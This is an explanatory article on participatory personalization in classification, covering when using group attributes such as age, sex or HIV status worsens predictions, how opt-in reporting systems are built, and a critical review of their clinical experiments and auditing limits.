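# Participatory Personalization in Classification: Letting People Choose Whether a Model Uses Their Personal Data

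## Why sharing personal data can make a prediction worse

Participatory personalization is an approach to machine learning that lets people decide, when a model makes a prediction about them, whether it may use facts such as their age, sex or HIV status. Hailey Joren, Chirag Nagpal, Katherine Heller and Berk Ustun proposed it in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, a spotlight paper at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, a major machine-learning conference. They use the term "participatory system" for a model that offers this choice and shows people how much accuracy they stand to gain by sharing. James, Ustun and colleagues first presented the idea at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop, in *Participatory Systems for Personalized Prediction* (Joren appears there as Hailey James). A preprint of the full paper followed in February 2023.

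"Participatory Personalization in Classification" starts from the fact that sharing personal data sometimes makes a prediction less accurate for the person who shares it. This is a reason to let people choose whether a model uses their data, though a less obvious one than privacy.

Classification means sorting cases into categories, such as patients with and without a disease, and a classifier is a model that learns to do this from past cases with known answers. A group attribute is a categorical fact about a person that a model can use as an input. Some group attributes are sensitive. For example, the SAPS II score, which predicts death in intensive care, includes whether the patient has AIDS, and the Denver HIV Risk Score includes sexual practices. Both examples come from *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022; published at ICML 2023). Other group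 attributes, such as lab test results, take money or time to obtain. A group is all the people who share the same value for every group attribute, so two sexes and three age bands make six groups.

A generic model is one that learns without the group attributes, and a personalized model is one that learns with them. The error rate is the share of people whom a model classifies wrongly. For a group $g$, the gain from personalization is the difference between two error rates:

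$$\text{gain}_g = R_g(\text{generic}) - R_g(\text{personalized})$$

where $R_g$ is the error rate within that group. A positive gain means that the group's data bought it better predictions. A negative gain means that the group would have done better to keep the data to itself.

According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, developers add group attributes because they believe the attributes can only help. This is nearly true for the population as a whole. Training looks for the settings with the lowest total loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions), and a model with extra inputs can always give them zero weight and so match the generic model on the training data. But this guarantee covers only the total loss, so predictions for one group can get worse as long as those for other groups improve by more.

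### A worked example with four groups

Joren and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented data on 101 people, whose only recorded characteristics are sex and age (younger or older). People of the same sex and age category all have the same true answer. Suriyakumar and colleagues use the same example with the age labels swapped.

| Group | True positives in the data | True negatives in the data | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model | Fewer errors with personalization |
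|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Older men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Younger men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | −24 |
| Everyone | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 | 26 |

The generic model can't tell people apart, so it predicts the more common label, negative, for everyone and makes 50 errors. The personalized model makes 24, which improves the overall error rate, the usual measure, from about 50% to about 24%. But all 24 errors are on older women, and the generic model made no errors on them.

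The cause is the form of the model. It is a linear classifier with a one-hot encoding, meaning that each category gets its own yes-or-no input with its own weight. The score for each person is then a sum: a baseline $b$, plus $s$ if the person is a woman, plus $a$ if the person is older. The model predicts positive when the score is above zero. To get the first three groups right it needs:

- younger men negative, so $b < 0$;
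- younger women positive, so $b + s > 0$;
- older men positive, so $b + a > 0$.

Adding the last two lines gives $2b + s + a > 0$, and therefore $b + s + a > -b > 0$. Since $b + s + a$ is the score of an older woman, a model that classifies everyone else correctly must predict positive for older women, who are all negative. In this population, being a woman raises the chance of a positive answer among the young and lowers it among the old. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a sum of separate terms for sex and age cannot represent it.

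Any rule of this kind must therefore get at least one whole group wrong. The groups have 25, 25, 27 and 24 people, so the rule with the fewest errors is the one that gets the smallest group, older women, wrong. With two more older women in the data, the rule with the fewest errors would have got a different group wrong.

Errors fall to 0 here if each group can pick its model. Older women pick the generic model, younger women and older men pick the personalized one, and younger men can pick either. This requires no new learning method, because the generic model already classifies older women correctly.

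Giving each combination of sex and age its own weight solves the problem in this example, but not in general, because groups can also differ in how the other inputs relate to the outcome. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) constructs a case in which the same feature predicts opposite outcomes in two groups. A separate linear classifier for each group makes no errors, while any single linear classifier makes some, even with group membership as an input. The drawback of separate classifiers is that each one learns from fewer people.

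### The sleep apnea data

Invented data can show that something is possible and little more. For a real case, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two models to screen 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Both used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The personalized model also had a one-hot encoding of sex and age band. These are the error rates on the training data:

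| Group | Patients | Generic model | Personalized model | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

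The personalized model lowered overall error by one point, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have kept it, even though it performed worse for men under 30 and women over 60.

A rise of 2.8 points among 49 men is only one or two extra mistakes, and a rise of 2.6 points among 123 women is about three. This table alone is not enough to conclude that personalization generally harms young men with suspected apnea, although Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects carry over to test data. Models with more inputs often do worse on new patients because they have fitted chance patterns in the training data. That can't explain these losses, because the personalized model did worse on the patients it was trained on.

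The encoding is the same kind as in the four-group example, so an interaction between age and sex is a plausible cause. Suriyakumar and colleagues also list the choice among candidate models, a change in the population after training, and training that minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate.

"Participatory Personalization in Classification" calls such harms silent and avoidable. Developers notice them only if they compute the gain from personalization for each combination of attributes, and few do. The harms are avoidable because a group with a negative gain could have had better predictions from a model that takes no extra effort to design.

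### Rationality and envy-freeness

Suriyakumar and colleagues turn the complaint into two conditions that a personalized model should meet. Rationality requires that every group's error rate under the personalized model be no higher than under the generic model, so that no gain is negative. Envy-freeness requires that no group could lower its error rate by passing itself off as another group. With $h_0$ for the generic model and $h_g$ for the personalized model when a person reports group $g$, the conditions are:

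$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}) \quad \text{for every pair of groups } g, g'$$

The personalized model fails both conditions for older women in the four-group example. They would get perfect predictions from the generic model or by claiming to be young men. Joren and colleagues call a failure of the first condition a rationality violation, or "worsenalization". Suriyakumar and colleagues show that when both conditions hold, people get the lowest expected error by reporting their group truthfully.

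The two conditions come from Ustun and colleagues, who wrote them for sets of classifiers with one classifier per group. They adapted the work of Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), who borrowed envy-freeness from the economics of fair division in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. Most work on fair machine learning had asked for parity, meaning equal treatment or equal outcomes across groups. Zafar and colleagues instead asked whether each group would prefer what it gets to the alternatives.

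*Fairness without Harm* uses another invented case to show why this matters in medicine. Two groups of nearly equal size have opposite patterns of disease. A single model that ignores group membership fits the slightly larger group, with an error rate of 33% for that group and about 67% for the other. Forcing equal accuracy gives both groups an error rate of 50%, while using a separate model for each group gives both 33%. Parity here makes the larger group worse off without giving the smaller group the best prediction available to it. Ustun and colleagues therefore want models to use group attributes, provided that every group benefits. They base this on two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (do the best one can) and non-maleficence (do no harm). *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the approach to settings where the developer has no demographic data.

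The conditions compare averages, so a group can show a positive gain even though some of its members get a wrong answer that the generic model would have got right. They also assume that people want accurate predictions. Patients usually do, but a loan applicant may want to be approved even if the prediction is wrong.

Checking whether personalization helps each group requires one extra model, the generic one, and a comparison for each group. This gets harder as more personal attributes are used, because the groups become more numerous and smaller. The sample size that Ustun and colleagues' theorem requires for each group grows with the inverse square of the accuracy gap, so if the gap is half as wide, four times as many people are needed. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, a theoretical paper, proves that with nineteen yes-or-no attributes, which define more than half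 a million groups, data on all eight billion people alive would not be enough to verify reliably that a personalized model benefits every group.

### Consent and collection limitation

Joren and colleagues base their case on accuracy and on two principles of data protection, informed consent and collection limitation. Collection limitation means that an organisation should gather no more personal data than it needs. The OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980, revised 2013), a non-binding recommendation, call for limits on collection and, "where appropriate", for the knowledge or consent of the person concerned. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding, limits personal data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, as quoted in *Data Protection for Organisations*,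 a guide from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it is only one of six lawful grounds for using personal data, as the IDPC explains in *Conditions for Valid Consent*.

These rules may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR. Talks on the final text were still to come.

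Neither text mentions gains or generic models, and applying either text to the older women in the four-group example takes some interpretation. Still, it is hard to see how their age and sex could be necessary for a prediction when including them turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. With an ordinary personalized model, these women would still be asked for both and would have no way of finding out that sharing them would make the prediction worse.

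## What a participatory system is and how one is built

Joren and colleagues define a participatory system by the choices it offers and by two requirements on the accuracy of the resulting predictions. A developer can therefore test whether a model qualifies.

### The reporting interface

The choices form a tree, which Joren and colleagues call the reporting interface. Each node is a reporting option, a combination of reported and withheld attributes. A person at the root has reported nothing. Each branch away from the root is a decision to report more, and the height of the tree is the largest number of such decisions anyone can face.

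The symbol ∅ marks a withheld attribute. Suppose the attributes are HIV status and age. A 45-year-old patient with HIV can report neither attribute and stay at the root, [∅, ∅], report only HIV status, [HIV+, ∅], or report both, [HIV+, 30+]. The parent of a reporting option $r$, written $\text{pa}(r)$, is the node one step closer to the root. An ordinary personalized model accepts only complete reports, so patients cannot withhold either attribute. In a participatory system, each node has an assigned model, and a patient's prediction depends on the node where the patient stopped as well as the usual inputs, such as blood pressure.

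### The two requirements

Write $f_T$ for a system with the tree $T$, and $R_r(f_T(\cdot, s))$ for the expected error rate among the people whom $r$ describes when they report $s$. As before, $h_0$ is the generic model. The requirements are:

$$\text{Baseline performance:} \quad R_r(f_T(\cdot, \varnothing)) \le R_r(h_0) \quad \text{for every } r$$

$$\text{Incentive compatibility:} \quad R_r(f_T(\cdot, r)) < R_r(f_T(\cdot, \text{pa}(r))) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ below the root}$$

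Baseline performance means that people who opt out do at least as well as they would under the generic model. (The conference paper states this as an equality, which fits the usual case where the generic model sits at the root.) James and colleagues, who call this "protect abstention," add that without it a developer could inflate every gain by giving people who opt out a needlessly bad model. The requirement can still offer some groups little protection, because the generic model is the best one for the population as a whole and may do badly for them. In the four-group example, the generic model was wrong about every younger woman.

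Incentive compatibility means that each additional piece of personal data people report lowers the model's expected error for them. The tree therefore cannot include an option that leaves accuracy unchanged. This builds collection limitation into the definition, because a developer may ask for an attribute only where the answer improves predictions.

Neither requirement deals with false reports. Incentive compatibility compares a full report with a less complete one, so it can hold for a group that would get better predictions by posing as another group. The definition therefore does not include envy-freeness, which would require that no group benefit from posing as another. The requirements again assume that people want accurate predictions. Joren and colleagues give organ transplants as an exception, because a patient may prefer an inaccurate estimate of the risk of organ failure.

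### Minimal, flat and sequential systems

Joren and colleagues describe three designs, which differ in the reports they allow.

In a minimal system, people either report every attribute and get a prediction from the personalized model, or report nothing and get one from the generic model. A developer who already has a personalized model needs to train only the generic one. With two yes-or-no attributes, there are five options, one for each of the four groups and one for reporting nothing.

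A flat system lets people report any subset of the attributes in a single step. Each yes-or-no attribute can take either value or stay blank, so two attributes give nine options and three give 27. The developer can use a different model for each option.

In a sequential system people can also report a subset of their attributes, but they decide on one attribute at a time. At each step they compare two models, the one they have now and the one they would get by answering. James and colleagues point out that a person using a flat system with $k$ attributes has up to $2^k$ models to compare. The sequential design also suits information that patients must first obtain, such as a test result, because they can see what the test would add before they take it.

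The difference affects what people learn from the display. Joren and colleagues built all three kinds of system to predict death in intensive care, using data on 7,797 patients, with HIV status and age (under 30, or 30 and over) as the group attributes. In the sequential version, HIV status comes first. The first three columns of figures below show the displayed gains in percentage points. The last column is a subtraction explained later.

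| Patient | HIV status only (flat and sequential) | Both attributes (flat) | Adding age after HIV status (sequential) | Implied effect of HIV status alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-positive, 30 or over | 3.7 | 16.7 | 21.5 | −4.8 |
| HIV-positive, under 30 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| HIV-negative, 30 or over | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| HIV-negative, under 30 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.03 | 5.3 |

For example, an HIV-positive patient of 45 may be willing to report HIV status but unsure whether to add age. The sequential display correctly shows that adding age is worth 21.5 points. The flat display shows 3.7 points for HIV status and 16.7 for both, a difference of 13.0. This difference understates the value of adding age because 3.7 is an average over HIV-positive patients of all ages, while 16.7 applies only to the older ones. For HIV-positive patients under 30, the sequential display shows a gain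 of 0.0 from adding age, and the finished system leaves that option out.

The same figures expose a problem that the sequential display doesn't solve. If older HIV-positive patients gain 16.7 points from reporting both attributes, and 21.5 points come from the second step, then the first step must have cost them 4.8. For the younger patients the first step must have brought the whole 12.3. The average of −4.8 and 12.3 is 3.75, which agrees with the 3.7 on display. (The subtraction assumes that complete reports lead to equally accurate predictions in both systems. Their overall error rates are the same, 11.1%.)

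A 45-year-old HIV-positive patient who reports only their HIV status should expect worse predictions than the generic model would give, even though the display shows a gain of 3.7 points. Incentive compatibility permits this because HIV-positive patients gain as a group. Patients who also report their age get much better predictions, but partial reporting is meant to let people stop before then. One remedy would be to show the gain from reporting HIV status separately for each age band, which patients could read without revealing their age.

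### Why guessing the missing attributes is not enough

An easier way to let people withhold data is to keep the personalized model and fill in each missing value with a guess based on the person's other inputs, which is called imputation. People who opt out then get a prediction, but with no guarantee about its accuracy.

Wrong guesses are the obvious problem, but the baseline requirement can fail even when every guess is right. With perfect guesses, people in group $g$ who opt out get exactly the predictions they would have had by reporting, with an error rate of $R_g(h_g)$. Baseline performance then requires

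$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0)$$

which is the rationality condition from the previous section. It fails for every group with a negative gain. In the four-group example, perfect imputation would give all 24 older women the wrong prediction, and opting out would have made no difference to them.

Wrong guesses add another risk, even for groups that personalization doesn't harm. In that example, both models classify younger men correctly, but a younger man gets a wrong prediction if the developer guesses that he is older. A wrong guess can also help, as when an older woman is taken for a younger man and gets a correct prediction. Because the outcome depends on a guess that the person never sees, it is hard to tell people what they would lose by opting out. Joren and colleagues also find such losses in clinical data.

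### How the algorithm builds a system

The learning algorithm works with any type of classifier. It needs a pool of candidate models, one set of patients for assigning models to nodes, and another set for pruning, which removes options that don't improve performance.

The pool must contain at least a generic and a personalized model. By default it also includes models that learn only from the people in one reporting group, such as women or women over 60, because a single model may have to sacrifice accuracy for one group to improve it for another. Training a large pool takes little time. James and colleagues report that training 126 candidates for a dataset of 1,341 patients with cardiogenic shock (a failure of the heart to pump enough blood) took 6.5 seconds on one processor with logistic regression and 27.5 seconds with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

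#### Listing the possible trees

Minimal and flat systems each have only one possible tree. A sequential system can ask its questions in any order, and the order can differ between branches. For example, men might report age before HIV status, while women report HIV status before age. The algorithm lists the possible trees by picking a first attribute, listing every tree for the remaining attributes, and attaching those trees below the first question in every combination.

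With three yes-or-no attributes, there are three choices for the first question. Each of its three branches (yes, no and declined) then has two choices for the next question. That makes $3 \times 2^3 = 24$ trees, the figure Joren and colleagues give. If the developer fixes the order of the questions, only one tree remains.

James and colleagues state that listing the trees is practical for up to about eight attributes. Their formula for the maximum number of trees gives 55,296 for four yes-or-no attributes and about 845 trillion for five, so the statement can only be true if other constraints remove nearly all the trees. The developer can reduce the number by fixing part of the order, stopping after a set number of trees, or excluding trees whose final groups contain too few patients.

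#### Assigning a model to each node

Starting at the root, the algorithm considers, for each node, every model that needs only the attributes reported there. For people who report age and sex, this includes models that use both, either one, or neither. It then assigns the node the model with the lowest error for that group on the assignment data.

The generic model is always among the candidates, so no node can do worse than the generic model on those data. This is not guaranteed for new patients, although Joren and colleagues say it carries over to them. The candidate that performs best on one set of patients usually performs a little better on them than it would on new patients, especially if it was also trained on that set. The next step therefore uses different patients.

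#### Pruning from the bottom up

Assignment can leave options in the tree that bring no gain, for example when a node and its parent have the same model. The algorithm therefore starts at the ends of the branches and compares each node with its parent. With $\Delta_r(r, \text{pa}(r))$ for the reduction in error that group $r$ gets by reporting $r$ and not just the parent's attributes, it tests

$$H_0: \Delta_r(r, \text{pa}(r)) \le 0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_A: \Delta_r(r, \text{pa}(r)) > 0$$

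An option stays only if the data give enough evidence to reject $H_0$, the hypothesis that the extra report doesn't help. Otherwise the algorithm removes it. Once all the options below a node have gone, the node itself is at the end of a branch and goes through the same test. (The supplement by Joren and colleagues prints the inequality the wrong way round. Read literally, it would keep the options that raise the error rate.)

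The default for error rates is McNemar's test, which uses only the patients on whom the two models disagree to test whether the node's model is right more often than its parent's. For ranking tasks, such as deciding whom to treat first, the default is DeLong's test. It compares the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

The system therefore asks for data only when a test shows a gain from reporting it. This spares people pointless questions but disadvantages small groups, where even a real gain may not show up clearly enough to pass the test. Pruning also gives only limited privacy protection. In the intensive-care example, an HIV-positive patient has a reason to report being 30 or over and no option to report being under 30, so anyone who sees a blank can guess that the patient is probably young.

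#### Choosing a tree, and a greedy shortcut

For a sequential system, the algorithm returns every tree it has assigned and pruned. The default is the tree that requests the least data, but a developer can choose another, such as one that always requests HIV status last.

When there are too many trees to list, Joren and colleagues offer a greedy alternative, which builds a single tree one question at a time. At each node $r$ it picks the attribute $A^*$ with the best worst case:

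$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \; \min_{r'} \; \Delta_{r'}(r', r)$$

Here $A$ runs over the attributes not yet used on that branch, and $r'$ over the groups that result from asking about $A$. The method chooses an attribute that gives both groups 2 points over one that gives one group 10 and the other 0. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* also emphasizes the worst-off group, defining the "benefit of personalization" as the smallest gain that any group can expect. The greedy method is faster, but it may miss the tree with the largest overall gain, and it leaves the developer no other trees to choose from.

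#### The limit set by data

Joren and colleagues expect the number of patients to limit developers before computing time does. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and each group needs enough people both to train a model and to measure its gain. By default, each final group in a tree must contain at least one positive case, at least one negative case, and more people than the model has input features.

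The sleep apnea data have 26 features, so each group needs at least 27 patients. The 1,152 patients could fill at most 42 such groups, even if they were spread evenly and none were set aside for pruning or testing. That is enough for five yes-or-no attributes, which define 32 groups, but not for six. Eight attributes would require at least 6,912 patients. Even 27 patients per group is very few for measuring a gain, because one extra mistake raises the group's error rate by 3.7 percentage points.

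## What the experiments on clinical data show

Joren and colleagues tested participatory systems on six sets of medical records. Two are the sleep apnea and intensive-care data described above. Another two, from the eICU and MIMIC-III databases, cover patients with cardiogenic shock, and the models predict who will die in intensive care. The last two come from a US cancer registry, and the models predict who will die within five years of a colon or lung cancer diagnosis. The cancer and apnea models use age and sex as group attributes, and the cardiogenic shock models also use race.

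For each dataset, the researchers kept 20% of the patients for the final test and used the rest for training, assignment, pruning and estimating the gains to display. They compared the three participatory designs with ordinary personalized models and with the same models run on imputed attributes. They did this with two model classes (logistic regression and random forests) and two measures (error rate and AUC).

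No real person made a choice in these experiments. Joren and colleagues assumed that patients report an attribute whenever the estimated gain is positive, and they mostly picked tasks where they expected patients to share readily. The test errors with logistic regression were:

| Prediction task | Patients | Groups | Ordinary model (one-hot) | Minimal | Flat | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
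| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | 1,341 | 8 | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC-III | 5,289 | 8 | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Intensive care, HIV and age | 7,797 | 4 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Colon cancer | 29,211 | 6 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| Lung cancer | 120,641 | 6 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

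### The opt-out and the extra models

The minimal system adds only an opt-out to an ordinary model, while the flat and sequential systems also draw on many models. Joren and colleagues point out that comparing them separates the effect of the opt-out from the effect of using many models.

The opt-out alone barely changes overall error. The largest change is 0.2 percentage points, and error rose on the eICU data. Error drops sharply only when the system uses many models. The other experiments in Joren and colleagues' supplement show the same pattern. With random forests, the opt-out changes error by at most 0.3 points, while the flat system cuts error on the sleep apnea data from 26.3% to 12.2%.

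The minimal system does better, though, at protecting groups that personalization harms, which is the purpose of the opt-out. The ordinary one-hot model had ten detected rationality violations among the 38 groups in the six datasets, and the minimal system had none. Much of this follows from the design. Pruning left only ten groups with a reason to report anything, and the other 28 received the generic model, so personalization could not harm them. For lung cancer, pruning removed every group, so the participatory system was just the generic model.

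The count of ten is also uncertain. Joren and colleagues tested each group at a 10% significance level, so about four of 38 groups would fail by chance even if personalization made no difference to anyone. In the sleep apnea data, the group with the detected violation was men aged 30 to 60. But in Suriyakumar and colleagues' comparison on the same patients, men of that age gained slightly and two other groups lost, so it is hard to say which patients the opt-out protects.

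#### Would a compulsory system do as well?

A hospital could use many models without offering any choice, by collecting every attribute from everyone and giving each group the best model in the pool. Joren and colleagues report no such system, so their results don't show that choice caused the large drops.

On both cardiogenic shock datasets and the intensive-care dataset, the flat system requested every attribute from every group, and the simulated patients reported them all. A compulsory system with the same assigned models would have made the same predictions, so the falls from 21.4% to 10.2% and from 20.4% to 11.1% did not result from anyone opting out.

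These drops are also surprisingly large. The eICU data have about 168 patients per group, so a model that learns from one group alone must fit 49 inputs to at most 134 patients. Such models usually do badly on new patients, yet here test error halved. The random forest results are even harder to explain. Training a separate model for each group lets a linear method capture interactions, but a forest can already do that by splitting patients by age and sex. Joren and colleagues point to differences between groups and don't examine the forests separately. They say their code is in a public repository, and it would be useful to check the results by running a compulsory system built from the same pool.

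#### What the error rates measure

In the intensive-care data, 12.8% of patients died, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone would have an error of 12.8%, lower than the ordinary model's 20.4%. Based on the supplement's figures, always predicting the more common outcome would give an error of 16.9% for lung cancer and 23% for sleep apnea, in each case lower than the error of any system in the table above.

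The likely explanation is that the researchers balanced the two outcomes in training or scoring, so that deaths counted as much as survivals. That would be sensible, since a rule that never predicts death is useless in a hospital, but their description of the set-up doesn't mention it. If they did this, the percentages are fine for comparing models, but patients can't use them to judge how often a prediction about them would be wrong.

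### Checking the headline claims

Joren and colleagues state that flat and sequential systems improve the gains for every reporting group on five of the six datasets. For flat systems this is nearly right: no group lost accuracy on five datasets, although on three of them at least one group gained nothing. For sequential systems the number is four, because one sleep apnea group did 0.4 points worse than with the generic model. (The loss was too small to count as a detected violation.)

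The exception for both designs is MIMIC-III, where one group did 1.6 points worse than with the generic model, a difference of about two patients in a test group of average size. This is a detected violation, and it is larger than the worst loss under the ordinary model, 0.9 points. Neither design had a violation in the experiments that used AUC with logistic regression or error rate with random forests.

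"Participatory Personalization in Classification" also claims better performance with less personal data on all six datasets. Sequential systems requested between 58% and 92% of the personal data an ordinary model needs, but flat systems requested all of it on three datasets.

The lower figures for data use may not reflect how many patients were spared a question, because they probably count every group equally. The paper defines data use as an average weighted by group size, but every reported value is a whole number divided by the number of groups times the number of attributes. For example, the sequential system's 83.3% on the eICU data is 20 out of 24. This pattern would be an odd coincidence if group sizes entered the calculation. If each group does count equally, sparing a handful of patients one question lowers the figure as much as sparing thousands.

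### Losses from imputation

Joren and colleagues built the imputed models with nearest-neighbour imputation, which fills in a patient's missing attributes from the patients whose other inputs are most similar. This changed the one-hot model's overall error by at most 0.3 points. Imputation was riskier with a second ordinary model, which has a separate input for each full combination of attributes. It raised that model's error from 20.7% to 29.4% on the intensive-care data, 7.7 points worse than the generic model, but lowered it by 1.4 points on the sleep apnea data.

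Imputation risk, a separate measure, is the largest loss that any group would suffer if the model assigned its members to another group. For the one-hot model, it was 4.9 points on sleep apnea, 4.6 on the eICU data and 0.5 on lung cancer. Joren and colleagues write that "every intersectional group" could lose 4.6 points on the eICU data, but by their definition this figure applies only to the worst case.

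The group-level results for imputation are unusable. On all six datasets, the imputed models have exactly the same ranges of group gains and counts of violations as the ordinary models, which suggests a copying error. In one case the range is impossible, because an overall loss of 7.7 points cannot be the average of group gains between 0.0 and 2.7 points. The claim that imputation causes rationality violations on five of the six datasets depends on these figures, but the argument against imputation in the previous section is a matter of logic and does not.

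### How small a gain can anyone detect?

Mistakes on the eICU data fell from about 57 to 27 among 268 test patients, which is too large a drop to be a fluke of a small test set. The claim that every group gains is in doubt, because an average group has only about 34 test patients and one patient accounts for about three percentage points. The smallest group gain that Joren and colleagues report is 3.1 points, or about one patient. The largest is 20.9 points, or about seven patients, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

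Even in larger groups, a gain from personalization in the training data can become a loss in new data. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, which Ustun co-wrote, compares a generic and a personalized model on census data, with about 24,700 people in the training sample and as many in the test sample. For two of the eight groups, with 265 and 986 people in the training sample, the personalized model did better than the generic one on that sample but worse on the test sample.

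The same paper derives a limit on how reliable any test of this claim can be, and *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) tightens and extends it. An auditor must decide whether every group gains at least $\epsilon$ or at least one group gains nothing. The probability of error, $P_e$, averages the chances of the two possible mistakes, so deciding by coin toss gives a $P_e$ of 50%.

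The proof takes two situations that are hard to tell apart. In one, personalization makes no difference to any group's error rate. In the other, it harms a single group by $\epsilon$, and the auditor doesn't know which. With $d$ groups of $m$ patients each, even the best test has a worst-case error of at least

$$P_e \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d}}\sqrt{(1+\epsilon^2)^m - 1}\right)$$

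More groups give the harm more places to hide, and more patients per group make it easier to find. To bring this bound down to 25%, the auditor needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1+d)}{\ln(1+\epsilon^2)} \approx \frac{\ln(1+d)}{\epsilon^2}$$

For eight groups and a gain of one percentage point ($\epsilon = 0.01$), the required sample is about 22,000 patients per group, but the eICU data have 168 per group.

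This number is pessimistic because the formula is for the noisiest case, in which, for each patient, exactly one of the two models is right. Real models mostly agree. If exactly one is right for only a share $q$ of patients, the general theorem of Cornelis and colleagues replaces $\epsilon^2$ in the formula with $\epsilon^2/q$. With $q$ at one fifth, the requirement falls to about 4,400 patients per group.

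The next table applies this version to the six test sets, assuming equal groups. The third column gives the smallest gain that keeps the bound at or below 25%.

| Prediction task | Test patients per group | Smallest testable gain (points) | Smallest group gain reported, sequential system (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 38 | 10.2 | −0.4 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | 34 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC-III | 132 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
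| Intensive care, HIV and age | 390 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Colon cancer | 974 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Lung cancer | 4,021 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Only the intensive-care data could support the claim that every group gains, and even that depends on the generous assumption that the groups are of equal size. A dataset that meets the limit may still be too small for the test an auditor uses.

*On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* gives a rule of thumb that each group should have more people than there are groups. The eICU data easily meet it, with 168 people per group and 8 groups, so the rule is far too lenient for small datasets. The tighter bound also lowers the paper's other limits. For a one-point gain and 50,000 patients, it allows one yes-or-no attribute, where the original bound allowed three. With data on everyone alive, the point at which there are too many attributes falls from nineteen to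 seventeen.

#### Two datasets where the effects proved untestable

Cornelis and colleagues applied their bound to models that predict whether a patient in MIMIC-III will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They personalized by age and race, which gave four groups, and tested on 13,337 patients. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points for older white patients and fell by 2.2 points for younger non-white patients. They set $\epsilon$ at 0.2 points and found that every possible test has a worst-case error above 40%. They expect that a developer in this position would keep the generic model.

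The other case is a much smaller dataset on heart disease. The paper estimates that the smallest gain it could test for in this dataset is 11.6 points, and no group's measured gain exceeded 10 points.

When the model predicted the length of stay itself, the bound on error for prediction accuracy fell below 5%, so the number of patients was no longer an obstacle in principle. Compared with a yes-or-no prediction, a predicted number of days can give more information per patient about which model is better, because it shows how far each model was from the truth and not only whether it was right.

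Cornelis and colleagues also apply the idea of a gain to explanations as well as predictions. An explanation here is a list of the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. They prove that personalization can make explanations better or worse without changing accuracy. A participatory system that displays only gains in accuracy would not show people this effect.

### Continuous attributes and free text

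All of these results depend on measuring gains group by group. Joren and colleagues name continuous attributes and unstructured data as future work.

Few people share the same value of a continuous attribute, such as exact age or a hormone level. A developer can divide the range into bands, as the experiments do with age, but wide bands average over people who may gain very different amounts, and narrow bands soon run into the limits above. Joren and colleagues think continuous attributes may need a different approach.

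Unstructured data, such as speech or free text, have no fixed list of attributes for people to report or withhold. Joren and colleagues see a possible solution when each person provides several observations, as in speech recognition. A developer could then compare the generic and personalized models on many recordings of the same speaker and estimate how much personalization helps that speaker, without having to estimate it for a group. This wouldn't work for predicting whether a patient will die in intensive care, because each patient has only one outcome.

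## Does this choice amount to informed consent?

Joren and colleagues present participatory systems as a way to put informed consent into practice, and they compare them to markets in which people trade personal information for accuracy. For the trade to count as informed consent, five things have to be true:

- People weigh accuracy against the cost of disclosure.
- They want accurate predictions.
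- A group's average gain gives each member a reason to report, and to report truthfully.
- Opting out costs nothing and reveals nothing.
- People understand the gains they see.

### Weighing accuracy against disclosure

Joren and colleagues model the choice with a utility function. Person $i$, who reports $r$ to the system $f_T$, gets

$$u_i(r; f_T) = b_i(r; f_T) - c_i(r)$$

where $b_i$ is the benefit of reporting and $c_i$ is the cost. The benefit rises as the expected error falls. The cost is zero for people who report nothing, and it never falls as they report more. Each person picks the option with the highest utility.

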